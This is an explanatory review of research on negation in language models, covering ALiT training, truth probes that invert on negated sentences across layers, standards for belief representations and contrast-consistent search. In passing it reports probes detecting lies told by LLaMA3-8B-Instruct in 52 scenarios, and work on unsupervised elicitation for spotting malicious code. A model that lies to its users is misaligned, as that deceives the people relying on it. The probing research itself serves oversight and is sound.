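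Their training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), enlarges the change that "not" already makes to a model's scores. Suppose a model scores "Madrid" 10 and "Paris" 6 without "not", then 8 and 7 with it. Adding "not" lowers the score for "Madrid" by 2 and raises the score for "Paris" by 1, but "Madrid" still scores higher. ALiT multiplies both changes by the same number until "Paris" leads by 4, as "Madrid" originally did. Here that number is about 2.7, which gives new scores of about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". The model then learns to produce scores like these directly, while a penalty keeps its answers to ordinary questions the same.

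Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the factual benchmarks, PopQA, and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Fine-tuning taught the model a substitute answer borrowed from another question. Unlikelihood training penalised the original answer. Preference training (DPO) taught the model to prefer the borrowed answer to the original.

| Training | Changed answers, PopQA | Changed answers, other five | Right kind of answer, other five | Diversity of answers, PopQA |
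|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 47% | 97% | 91% |
| ALiT | 97% | 85% | 98% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning | 97% | 87% | 99% | 8% |
| Unlikelihood | 100% | 89% | 58% | 75% |
| Preference (DPO) | 100% | 99% | 53% | 74% |

Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one in each category. The fine-tuned model had learned to give the same few substitutes almost every time, which avoids repeating the original answer with little processing of the question. With the other two standard methods, nearly half of the changed answers on the other five benchmarks were no longer the right type of answer. ALiT avoided both problems, and the average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. All six benchmarks used the same four ways of inserting a negation, so the result doesn't show that the trained model would judge denials such as "Paris is not in Australia" any better.

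### Do the two explanations conflict?

Zhou and colleagues attribute errors to late heads that work against negation, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak. Both can be right, because the answer depends on the sum of all contributions, and the model outputs "Madrid" whenever the support for it exceeds the correction. Some shortcut heads may even be retrieval heads that "not" doesn't suppress enough, though nobody has tested this by running both methods on the same prompts.

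Two results look inconsistent, but they come from very different interventions. Zhou and colleagues improved the base version of Llama-3.1-8B by 17 points by restricting attention in every head from layer 17 onwards, and they needed only one given answer to score higher than another. Removing what five retrieval heads copied in the assistant version left 97% of its failures in place.

The tasks also differ in whether the prompt names what the model has to exclude. "Not an amphibian" does, so a model can build an alternative from the phrase. "What is not the capital of Spain?" excludes Madrid without mentioning it, so the model has no phrase to turn into an opposite. We should therefore expect more construction with the amphibian prompts and more suppression with the capital questions. The models that Doan and colleagues tested compared the events and polarities of two sentences, which seems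 to be another process.

The tasks may share an early signal that a negation is present. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), probes in the middle layers identified perfectly whether a sentence was negated, and most of them also worked well in languages they had not been trained on. How later parts of a model use such a signal seems to depend on the sentences tested. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced negation in a small, old model to a few attention heads, mostly in layers 4–6. Disabling them weakened the model's response to negation on the researchers' own sentences but slightly strengthened it on another set.

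### Do people exclude while models only suppress?

Yoon and colleagues contrast people, who use the original answer to exclude it, with models, which only suppress it. They are less firm about this contrast in their appendix, where they acknowledge that people may not process negation in strict steps.

Suppression is a standard part of how psychologists describe people's processing of negation. *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations* (Beltrán, Liu and de Vega, 2021) explains that the second step of the two-step account includes suppressing the negated situation. It describes an experiment in which people read "Every weekend, Maria bakes some bread but no cookies for the children" and then recognised "cookies" more slowly than "bread". In another, people answered questions about things they had just seen, such as whether a wine was red, and later recalled fewer of the things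 for which the correct answer had been "no". Suppression doesn't always happen, because some contexts keep the negated idea active. The further claim that negation reuses the brain's system for stopping actions is still a rather new hypothesis, according to the overview *The Processing of Negation and Polarity*.

None of these experiments asked people to name an alternative. The Hayling test is a closer parallel. Moore, Byrne and colleagues (2024) gave it to stroke patients and healthy adults in *Hayling and stroop tests tap dissociable deficits and network-level neural correlates*. People have to suppress the obvious ending of a sentence such as "The captain stayed with the sinking" and finish it with a word unconnected to "ship". Earlier research found that healthy people often do this by naming objects they can see in the room. A substitute such as "table" doesn't depend on "ship", much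 as the neurons in Gemma promote the same cities whatever the original answer was. The Hayling test penalises related words, whereas Yoon and colleagues wanted an answer of the same kind, but people evidently can suppress one answer and give a ready substitute.

The claim about models is also uncertain, because lowering the score of "Madrid" much more than that of "Paris" is already a way of excluding Madrid. The order of events in Gemma 3 12B supports the contrast better. The effect of "not" reached the last token mainly in layers 22–25, while the paths from words like "Spain" mattered most in layers 28–31, so the negation seems to arrive before the model has finished retrieving the answer. People reading phrases like "not good" show the opposite order and first interpret them as affirmative, as Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) note in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*. But Yoon and colleagues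 caution that they measured each path separately, so the peaks in Gemma don't prove a single sequence.

### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

Almost anything is a correct answer to this question, so a listener might reasonably assume that the "not" was a mistake and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and had a clear meaning, but told the grader not to reject a question for being unusual. They also didn't have people answer the negated questions, so we don't know how often a person would say "Madrid".

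People make mistakes on negated questions even when the purpose of the question is clear. *Negatively-Worded Multiple Choice Questions* (Chiavaroli, 2017) reports that such questions lead otherwise high-performing students to choose the wrong option, and that highlighting the negative word doesn't prevent this. A wrong answer to a negated question is therefore weak evidence that someone can't understand "not".

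If models treat the "not" as a slip, this could also explain the link with confidence, since a "not" is more likely to be a slip when the answer is obvious. This would explain errors on "by no means" poorly, because nobody types that by accident, so comparing the four forms of negation would help test the explanation. An explicit request such as "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain" would also help. Yoon and colleagues wrote an instruction-based version of their questions but left it out of the final benchmark. They also don't say whether the two commercial models could reason in writing before answering. Such reasoning can make answers to negated questions more consistent.

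Until someone runs these comparisons, the repetition rates of 37–71% measure how models respond to a strange question, and they may overstate how often models misread "not" in ordinary use. This objection applies less to Zhou and colleagues' prompts, such as "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:", which someone might actually write and which make clear what should follow. Small base models still did badly on these prompts, so strangeness can't be the whole explanation.

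## Does a truth direction found on affirmative sentences work on negated ones?

A truth direction found on affirmative sentences separates true from false negated sentences in some models and layers, but in others it labels almost all of them backwards. Researchers have reported both results since 2023 and have attributed the difference to the probe, the model or the layer. A mean-difference probe works where the general truth direction t_G is longer than the core-match direction t_P and reverses the labels where it is shorter, as derived earlier. The disagreement is therefore largely about what determines these two lengths.

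### A classifier for true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true to predict what comes next. For example, the sentence after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be a correction, while the one after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be about other planets. If the model has such a record, a classifier should be able to recover it from the model's activations.

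They collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they took true statements from tables and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT supplied the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could learn more complicated rules than a weighted sum. It read the activations from one layer of OPT-6.7b or LLaMA2-7b, two Meta models with 32 layers each. The researchers trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

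Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. The best of the five layers tested in OPT-6.7b was layer 20, where accuracy ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. Asking the same model directly, after giving it a few labelled examples, gave an accuracy of only about 54%. The activations therefore contained information about truth that carried over to new topics. But very few of the sentences were negated, so a classifier that ignored negation and tracked only whether the core claim was true would have done just as well.

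### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30b, a larger Meta model with 60 layers, and added 10,000 statements about capital cities. They then negated some of the statements about science and companies, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the percentage of statements the classifiers labelled correctly.

| Statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
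|---|---|---|---|
| Science, affirmative | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Science, negated | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, negated, after further training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies, affirmative | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Companies, negated | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Companies, negated, after further training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

The classifiers in the first two rows for each topic were trained only on affirmative statements about other topics. The "further training" rows are for new classifiers that were also trained on the affirmative statements about the test topic and the negated statements about the other one.

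About half of the negated statements were true, so a classifier that called them all false would score about 50%. A badly placed cut-off therefore can't explain a score of 37%. At the cut-off used, the classifier must have labelled more of the false negated statements "true" than of the true ones. The score also counts against one possibility that Levinstein and Herrmann raise, that such a classifier detects sentences that are "true and contain no negation", because a classifier that did this would also score about 50%. A classifier that ignored "not" and was otherwise as accurate as before would score about 18% on the science statements. The actual results lie between 18% and 50%, so the classifiers seem to have partly swapped true and false on negated statements.

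Levinstein and Herrmann conclude from the poor scores after further training that the original classifiers were probably not finding a representation of truth. This is too strong, because the new training data contained very few negated sentences. For the test on science, only 550 of roughly 16,600 training statements were negated, or about 3%. A classifier that ignored every "not" but otherwise judged every statement correctly would still get about 97% of them right. The experiment shows that adding a few negated sentences doesn't help much, but it didn't test a balanced training set.

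They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised method that trains a probe on pairs of statements and their denials without labelling either as true. Its accuracy was 50–57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible for this method. In two of the three layers, the probe had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. This failure differs from inversion because the CCS probe had found the vector b, which marks polarity, while the supervised classifiers had probably found something closer to t_P.

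### Opposed, then perpendicular, then aligned

In response to these failures, Marks and Tegmark used the simpler *cities* and *neg_cities* sentences. They plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along the two directions of greatest variation, found by principal component analysis. In early layers, true and false sentences separated along the same line in both sets, but in opposite directions. At layer 12 the lines of separation were roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned.

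The lines are perpendicular when t_G and t_P are equally long, as derived earlier, so t_G seems to have become longer than t_P at around layer 12.

Marks and Tegmark similarly suggest that early layers represent something like close association, which correlates with truth in *cities* and with falsehood in *neg_cities*, and that later layers represent a more abstract feature that correlates with truth in both. Their sentences can't show whether the early feature is association between words or the truth of the core claim, because the two always coincide in this template.

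Model size had a similar effect to depth. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements for "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y", but in LLaMA-2-70B the two directions were the same. In LLaMA-2-7B, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". This is only indirect evidence about negation, since replacing "larger" with "smaller" is not the same as adding "not".

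Probes trained on *cities* and *neg_cities* together generalised better than probes trained on *cities* alone. Most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish words, so training on negated sentences about cities helped with negation in another topic. Probes also generalised better in the larger models. One exception was a mean-difference probe trained on both sets, which did poorly in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this result.

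They also tested whether the model uses these directions when it answers. They added the truth direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how much the model's answer changed. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels a true one, or the reverse.

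| Source of the direction, LLaMA-2-13B | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, *cities* only | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Mean difference, both polarities | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, *cities* only | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression, both polarities | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Directions found on affirmative and negated statements together worked better, even though the test statements were all affirmative. One explanation is that averaging over both polarities removes t_P and leaves a direction closer to what the model uses. But training on opposites did not always help in this way. Combining the "larger" and "smaller" statements made the probes more accurate but reduced the effect of the mean-difference direction in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements.

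### Two directions and a probe that allows for both polarities

Bürger and colleagues argued that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace of activation space, spanned by t_G and t_P. They found this structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and called it universal because it appeared in models of different sizes and families.

They used it to build a classifier called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad restate the method in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). It works as follows:

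1. Collect the last-token activations for labelled true and false statements of both polarities, and subtract the average activation.
2. Find a truth direction by ordinary least squares. This chooses the weights whose weighted sum comes closest to +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The formula is θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where each row of X is an activation and y holds the truth labels.
3. Find a polarity direction with a logistic regression that separates affirmative from negated statements.
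4. Project each activation onto the two directions, which reduces it to two numbers, s for truth and q for polarity.
5. Train a final logistic regression on these two numbers, so that p(true) = σ(θ₁s + θ₂q + β).

The polarity direction in step 3 detects whether a sentence is negated. It plays the role of b in the earlier equation and is not t_P, despite the similar names. The balanced training data keep t_P out of the truth direction, and the polarity score lets the classifier use a different cut-off for each polarity. A made-up example shows why the second step can matter:

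| Sentence | s | q | s − 4q |
|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| False affirmative | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| True negated | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| False negated | −7 | −1 | −3 |

Within each polarity, s ranks the true sentence above the false one. But no single cut-off on s separates the two true sentences from the two false ones, because the false affirmative sentence scores higher than the true negated one. Subtracting four times the polarity score from s corrects this.

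TTPD distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Bürger and colleagues also tested it on 52 scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct lied. In their summary of the paper, they report accuracies of 95% for TTPD, 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for CCS on these scenarios. In the conference presentation, the figure for TTPD is 93.8%. These results show that a probe trained on simple affirmative and negated sentences can work well on other kinds of text, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from handling negation.

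### Could t_G be a mixture of other features?

A reader of the summary objected that t_G might be a combination of features that happen to agree with truth in the training data, rather than a basic feature of the model. One example was a feature that is positive for true sentences in English and false sentences in French. This feature would be indistinguishable from truth in English training data but would reverse on French text.

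As with negation, the probe inverts on French if the part of the fitted direction that depends on the language is longer than the part that tracks truth. The core-match direction t_P is another feature that can invert the probe, since it agrees with truth only when the data contain no negated sentences. Balancing affirmative and negated sentences removes only this feature.

Bürger agreed that this was possible, but replied that t_G came from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, and still worked reasonably well on new topics, other types of statement, the lie scenarios and other final tokens such as "!". These tests make it less likely that t_G depends heavily on topic or punctuation. They can't rule out that it depends on some other feature that was constant in the training data, and Bürger said that many more tests would be needed before we could be highly confident.

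Later results partly support the objection. Poulis and colleagues found that a direction from affirmative city sentences also worked on negated sentences at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on sentences that joined two facts with "and". It did much worse on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on those sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but mostly along another direction. A direction can therefore work on negated sentences without being a general measure of truth.

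### Is the probe or the model to blame?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion. They suspected that the classifiers had failed because the model itself did not represent truth consistently across negation. If so, even simple probes should work on a more capable model.

They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements in eight Llama models. Three were linear, and the fourth was a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. They then tested each probe on negated versions of the same statements, across six topics, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

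| Model | Topics on which probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results. This is evidence that the choice of probe was not the main problem. To check whether the probes were creating the truth direction themselves, Bao and colleagues also trained and tested probes on statements about animals using a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These probes had AUROCs of 0.50–0.58, compared with 1.0 on the real model.

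But the 0.5 threshold is so low that a probe with an AUROC of 0.51 would count as a success, although it would be useless in practice. The number of successes also doesn't show whether the other probes performed at chance or inverted completely. So the six successes for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct show only that its probes no longer inverted, not that they handled negation well.

Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger but older Llama-2-13B, which suggests that capability matters more than the number of parameters. Bao and colleagues tested only one layer in each model, choosing the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the scatter within each group. For Llama-2-7B, this separation had a clear peak across layers only for the statements about Spanish words. The results therefore don't show whether the weaker models lacked a general truth direction or had one at a different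 layer.

### The same probe at every layer

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative city sentences, then tested it on negated ones at the same layer. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences, but in layers 4–10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both kinds of sentence.

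At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variation in the activations, and t_G explained about 0.10. If these fractions are proportional to the squares of the vectors' lengths, t_P was nearly twice as long as t_G, which fits the inversion. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By the middle layers, t_G explained more of the variation than t_P, whose share was shrinking.

Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture shows a transitional stage in the model's processing. At layer 12, the core-match direction (t_P) is still strong and the general truth direction (t_G) has become equally strong, so a plot shows both clearly. A plot would show mostly t_P at layer 7 and mostly t_G at a later layer.

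This is a good objection to treating the picture at layer 12 as a fixed property of the model. The two directions can still describe the averages of the four cells at any layer, but their relative lengths change between layers. Bürger and colleagues' practical advice also still holds, because training on both polarities helps to find t_G wherever it exists.

The change across layers may also explain some of Bao and colleagues' results. They tested layer 12 of the base Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 of the instruct version. For Llama-2-13B, they used layer 13, just after the layer where Marks and Tegmark saw perpendicular lines. When the lines are nearly perpendicular, t_G and t_P are almost equally long, so small differences between topics could determine whether the AUROC is slightly above or below 0.5. Success on four of six topics is plausible there, even if the same models handle negation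 well a few layers later. Choosing the layer with the strongest separation doesn't avoid this problem, because a long t_P also separates true from false statements within each polarity.

The sequence matches the earlier two-step prediction, but it doesn't show that the later layers compute truth from the earlier t_P, since nobody removed t_P in this experiment. The early signal could also be word association, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, because Poulis and colleagues used the same kind of city sentences. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

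### A small model that inverts at half depth

Vicidomini found the inversion in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 of 28, which he chose because it worked best on affirmative sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the inversion stopped well before the middle of the network, so the smaller model seems to change from t_P to t_G later, or may never do so. Vicidomini tested negation only at layer 14, so we can't tell which.

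A second result confirms that t_P was the stronger direction. Vicidomini took pairs of sentences that differed in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's. He then looked for the direction that accounted for most of these differences across a mix of affirmative and negated pairs, without using the polarity labels. At layer 15, that direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G.

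The equation explains why this method finds t_P. The differences for the two kinds of pair are proportional to t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P. When their contributions are added up in equal numbers, the terms that mix the two vectors cancel. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the dominant direction is therefore that of the longer vector. A method that looks for the largest true–false difference without labels can find the core-match direction even in a balanced dataset, so balanced data help only if the method also uses the truth labels.

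Vicidomini's choice of layer also shows the risk of picking the layer that looks best on affirmative sentences, since the probe can invert on negated sentences at that layer.

### Late layers and negated questions

A probe on a deeper layer isn't always more reliable. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) left the statement unchanged and negated the question about it. A model answered a question and then judged its own answer. They trained a mean-difference probe on the last layer, just before the model replied to "Is the proposed answer correct?", and tested it on "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

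| What the model judged | Probe, negated question | Corrected probe, negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer was correct | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| Whether one statement followed from another | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| Whether a response was safe | 0.480 | 0.891 |

The values are AUROCs. The original probe had scored 0.815 with the ordinary question about correctness. The answer being judged had not changed, so the drop must come from how the model had to reply. "Yes" means the answer is right under one question and wrong under the other, and the probe had partly learned this difference. The probe did worst when the model had adapted its replies to the new meaning of "yes" and "no".

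To correct the probe, Jang and colleagues gave the model the same input with different instructions and computed the differences between the resulting activations. They found the few directions in which these differences varied most, typically about eight, and removed them from the probe's weights. This required no labels for correct answers, but the data included negated questions from other tasks, so the correction drew on examples of how a negated question changes the activations.

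The original probe illustrates the objection to t_G. Its training questions all had the same form, so it could not separate a judgement from the word that would express it. Jang and colleagues found that the judgement was already readable in intermediate layers and that the disruption appeared mainly in later ones. When a model is answering a question, the best layers to probe may therefore be those after the statement's truth becomes readable but before the form of the reply starts to affect the probe. The experiment doesn't show the same problem in later layers for a statement without a question.

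### Layer, capability or training data?

The main tests of probes trained only on affirmative sentences differ in several ways at once.

| Test | Model | Layers | Result on negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann | LLaMA 30b | 52, 56 and 60 of 60 | 37–56% accuracy |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 12 of 32 | above chance on no topics |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 33 of 80 | above chance on all six topics |
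| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4–10 of 32 | AUROC near 0 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | middle layers | good transfer |
| Vicidomini | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14 of 28 | AUROC 0.079 |

The layer is the explanation with the strongest evidence. Poulis and colleagues kept the model, sentences and training method the same, and changing the layer alone turned complete inversion into good transfer. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in a different model. However, the layer doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they used some of the last layers of a fairly large model. Azaria and Mitchell's results for OPT-6.7b suggest that very late layers might have lost some information about truth, since accuracy fell from 71% at layer 20 to 64% at the last layer. But a weaker signal would move accuracy closer to 50%, not below it.

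Capability probably matters too, but its effect is harder to measure. The results from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct are all consistent with this, as are those from the small Qwen model. More capable models may develop a longer t_G, or t_G may overtake t_P earlier in the network. Either would improve the score at a fixed relative depth. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test every layer in models of several sizes using the same sentences. The largest model tested dates from 2024, so these results don't show how probes behave on the strongest current models.

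Mixed training data explain a different part of the disagreement, because they change which direction the probe finds without changing what the model represents. At the same layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the affirmative direction gave inverted results on negated sentences while t_G worked well, so an inverted probe is poor evidence that a model has no general representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's small gains from mixed training are weak evidence against it, because only about 3% of the sentences in their main mixed training set were negated.

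The simplest safeguard is to train a truth probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. Researchers should also test the probe at several layers and score each polarity separately. Mixed data can't help at a layer where the model hasn't yet computed truth, and they protect only against the kinds of variation they include. For example, a probe trained on statements about cities that use "not" may still fail on a negated question.

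## Must a model that believes a claim also reject its denial?

Someone who is 80% sure that Paris is in France should be 20% sure that it is not. In general, the probabilities a person gives to a claim and to its denial should add up to 1. A classic argument for this norm uses bets. Suppose someone gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.8 and "Paris is not in France" a probability of 0.7. They should be willing to pay 80 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the first sentence is true, and 70 cents for the same bet on the second. Exactly one bet will pay out, so they will spend $1.50 and get back only $1.

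A probe that ignores "not" breaks this norm on every pair, because it gives a claim and its denial the same score. We could conclude that the model has no belief about where Paris is, or only that the probe measures something other than belief. To decide which, we need to know what an internal state has to do to count as a belief.

### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposed four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The two philosophers, who had earlier tested probes on negated statements, look for an internal representation of truth that helps determine what the model writes. Bets can't reveal a model's beliefs, because a model can't receive the winnings and may not care about money.

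| Standard | What it requires | What negation tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where we expect the model to know the answer. | Is it right about negated sentences too? |
| Coherence | It roughly follows logic and probability, covers combinations of sentences, and doesn't change with the wording. | Do a claim and its denial get opposite values? |
| Uniformity | The same method reads it on every subject. | Does a method that handles "not" for cities also handle it for animals? |
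| Use | It affects the model's output in the way a belief should. | Does changing it for a negated sentence change the model's answers to match? |

Accuracy isn't enough, since Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did well on affirmative statements but failed on negated ones. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers alter the representation and check whether the model's answers change. For example, if they push the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella. Marks and Tegmark ran this kind of experiment with their truth directions, but only on affirmative statements.

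Herrmann and Levinstein count the different truth directions for affirmative and negated city sentences as weak evidence against both uniformity and coherence. They would accept a representation that appears at different layers for different sentences, as long as a single method tells us which layer to check. So if a model computes the truth of negated sentences a few layers later, that alone doesn't count against belief.

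### People are inconsistent too

People also break the norms of probability, and we still say they believe things. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, citing work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on errors in human judgement. They require only enough coherence to make talk of beliefs useful, and don't say how much that is. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis treated coherence as a precondition for having any beliefs, but Davidson required only that a person's beliefs be largely coherent.

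The reply works for a model that makes occasional slips, but it does little to defend a representation that gives a claim and its denial the same value every time, because we couldn't say which of the two the model believes. The experiments on memory for denials don't help much either. Someone who forgets the "not" in "Tom is not romantic" comes to believe that Tom is romantic and will then reject the denial, so they still follow the norm even though they are mistaken.

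When a probe's readings are this incoherent, the first explanation to consider is a fault in the probe, because another direction at the same layer may work well, as one did in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Finding a truth direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the norm to train a probe. A supervised probe needs statements that people have labelled correctly, which is a problem if the model knows things that people don't. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs only pairs of texts that can't both be true:

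1. Write each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Save the model's activation at the last token of each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This step is called normalisation.
4. Train a probe that turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and choose its weights to make the average loss as small as possible.

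The loss for one pair is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is needed because a probe could otherwise satisfy the norm by assigning 0.5 to every claim.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
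| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

A CCS probe's outputs are not degrees of belief, even when the probe works. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that changing the outputs for a claim and its denial from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 always lowers the loss, however unsure the model is. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) tested CCS probes on two parts of the same model. The probe with the more confident outputs was right 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the other.

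Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a supervised probe. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. Correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect on the models, so the longer prompt itself may have disrupted the answers. The result therefore doesn't establish that the probe had found what the model believed even when its answers were wrong.

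### "Yes" and "No" instead of "not"

Burns and colleagues describe their direction as consistent across negations, but most of their pairs contrast two answers, such as "Yes" and "No", or "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Later work often keeps this format. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), for example, pairs "Cats are mammals. Yes." with "Cats are mammals. No." A probe can be perfectly consistent on such pairs even if a "not" inside the question never changes its output.

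Let a be +1 for a text ending in "Yes" and −1 for one ending in "No", and let y be +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The completed text is true when a × y = +1, just as truth was c × p for negated sentences. Normalisation subtracts the average of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. This removes a, which is the same for every text in a group. It doesn't remove truth if the right answers are evenly split between yes and no, because truth then averages zero within each group.

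But if the right answer is "yes" 99% of the time, truth almost coincides with *a*, and normalisation removes about 96% of the variance in truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unbalanced training sets, including one in which 99% of the computer commands were safe. None of the methods they tried, including CCS, worked reliably. This matters in practice because someone looking for rare malicious code won't have a balanced set.

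Pairs with a real "not" would be a better test in one respect, because the norm would rule out a probe that tracks only the core claim, the feature that misled the supervised probes. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have the same core claim, so such a probe might give both 0.9, for a loss of 1.45. But a probe that detects "not" and gives 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one would still satisfy the norm.

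Normalisation is supposed to prevent this, but it failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tried such pairs. Their published results came from probes with a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which could use differences between the two groups other than their averages. This would be harder with a linear probe, because its average score before the final squashing function is the same for both groups. But Levinstein and Herrmann tried several other set-ups, and none worked much better.

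### Any yes-or-no feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth. Any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, can define a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is 0. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is 0 too. A probe can therefore reach the lowest possible loss by answering "yes" exactly when the question has an even number of letters.

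Their second theorem starts from any existing probe. If we replace each of the probe's outputs for a single question with 1 minus that output, so that 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, the answer reverses but the loss stays the same. We can do this for any selection of questions, so for every possible pattern of answers there is a probe with the same loss as the original.

This proof needs a small correction to the confidence loss, which originally rewarded outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. The original formula gives outputs of 0.8 and 0.7 a total loss of 0.74, but gives their mirror image, 0.2 and 0.3, only 0.29. The corrected formula gives 0.29 for both pairs.

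Levinstein and Herrmann had made a similar argument with more natural features. The probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. But to satisfy the norm this way, a probe would have to detect the first property in affirmative sentences and the second in negated ones. If it detected "true and commonly believed" in both, an obscure truth and its denial would both score low, and the loss would be high. So the norm does exclude some properties other than truth, provided the probe detects the same property in both sentences.

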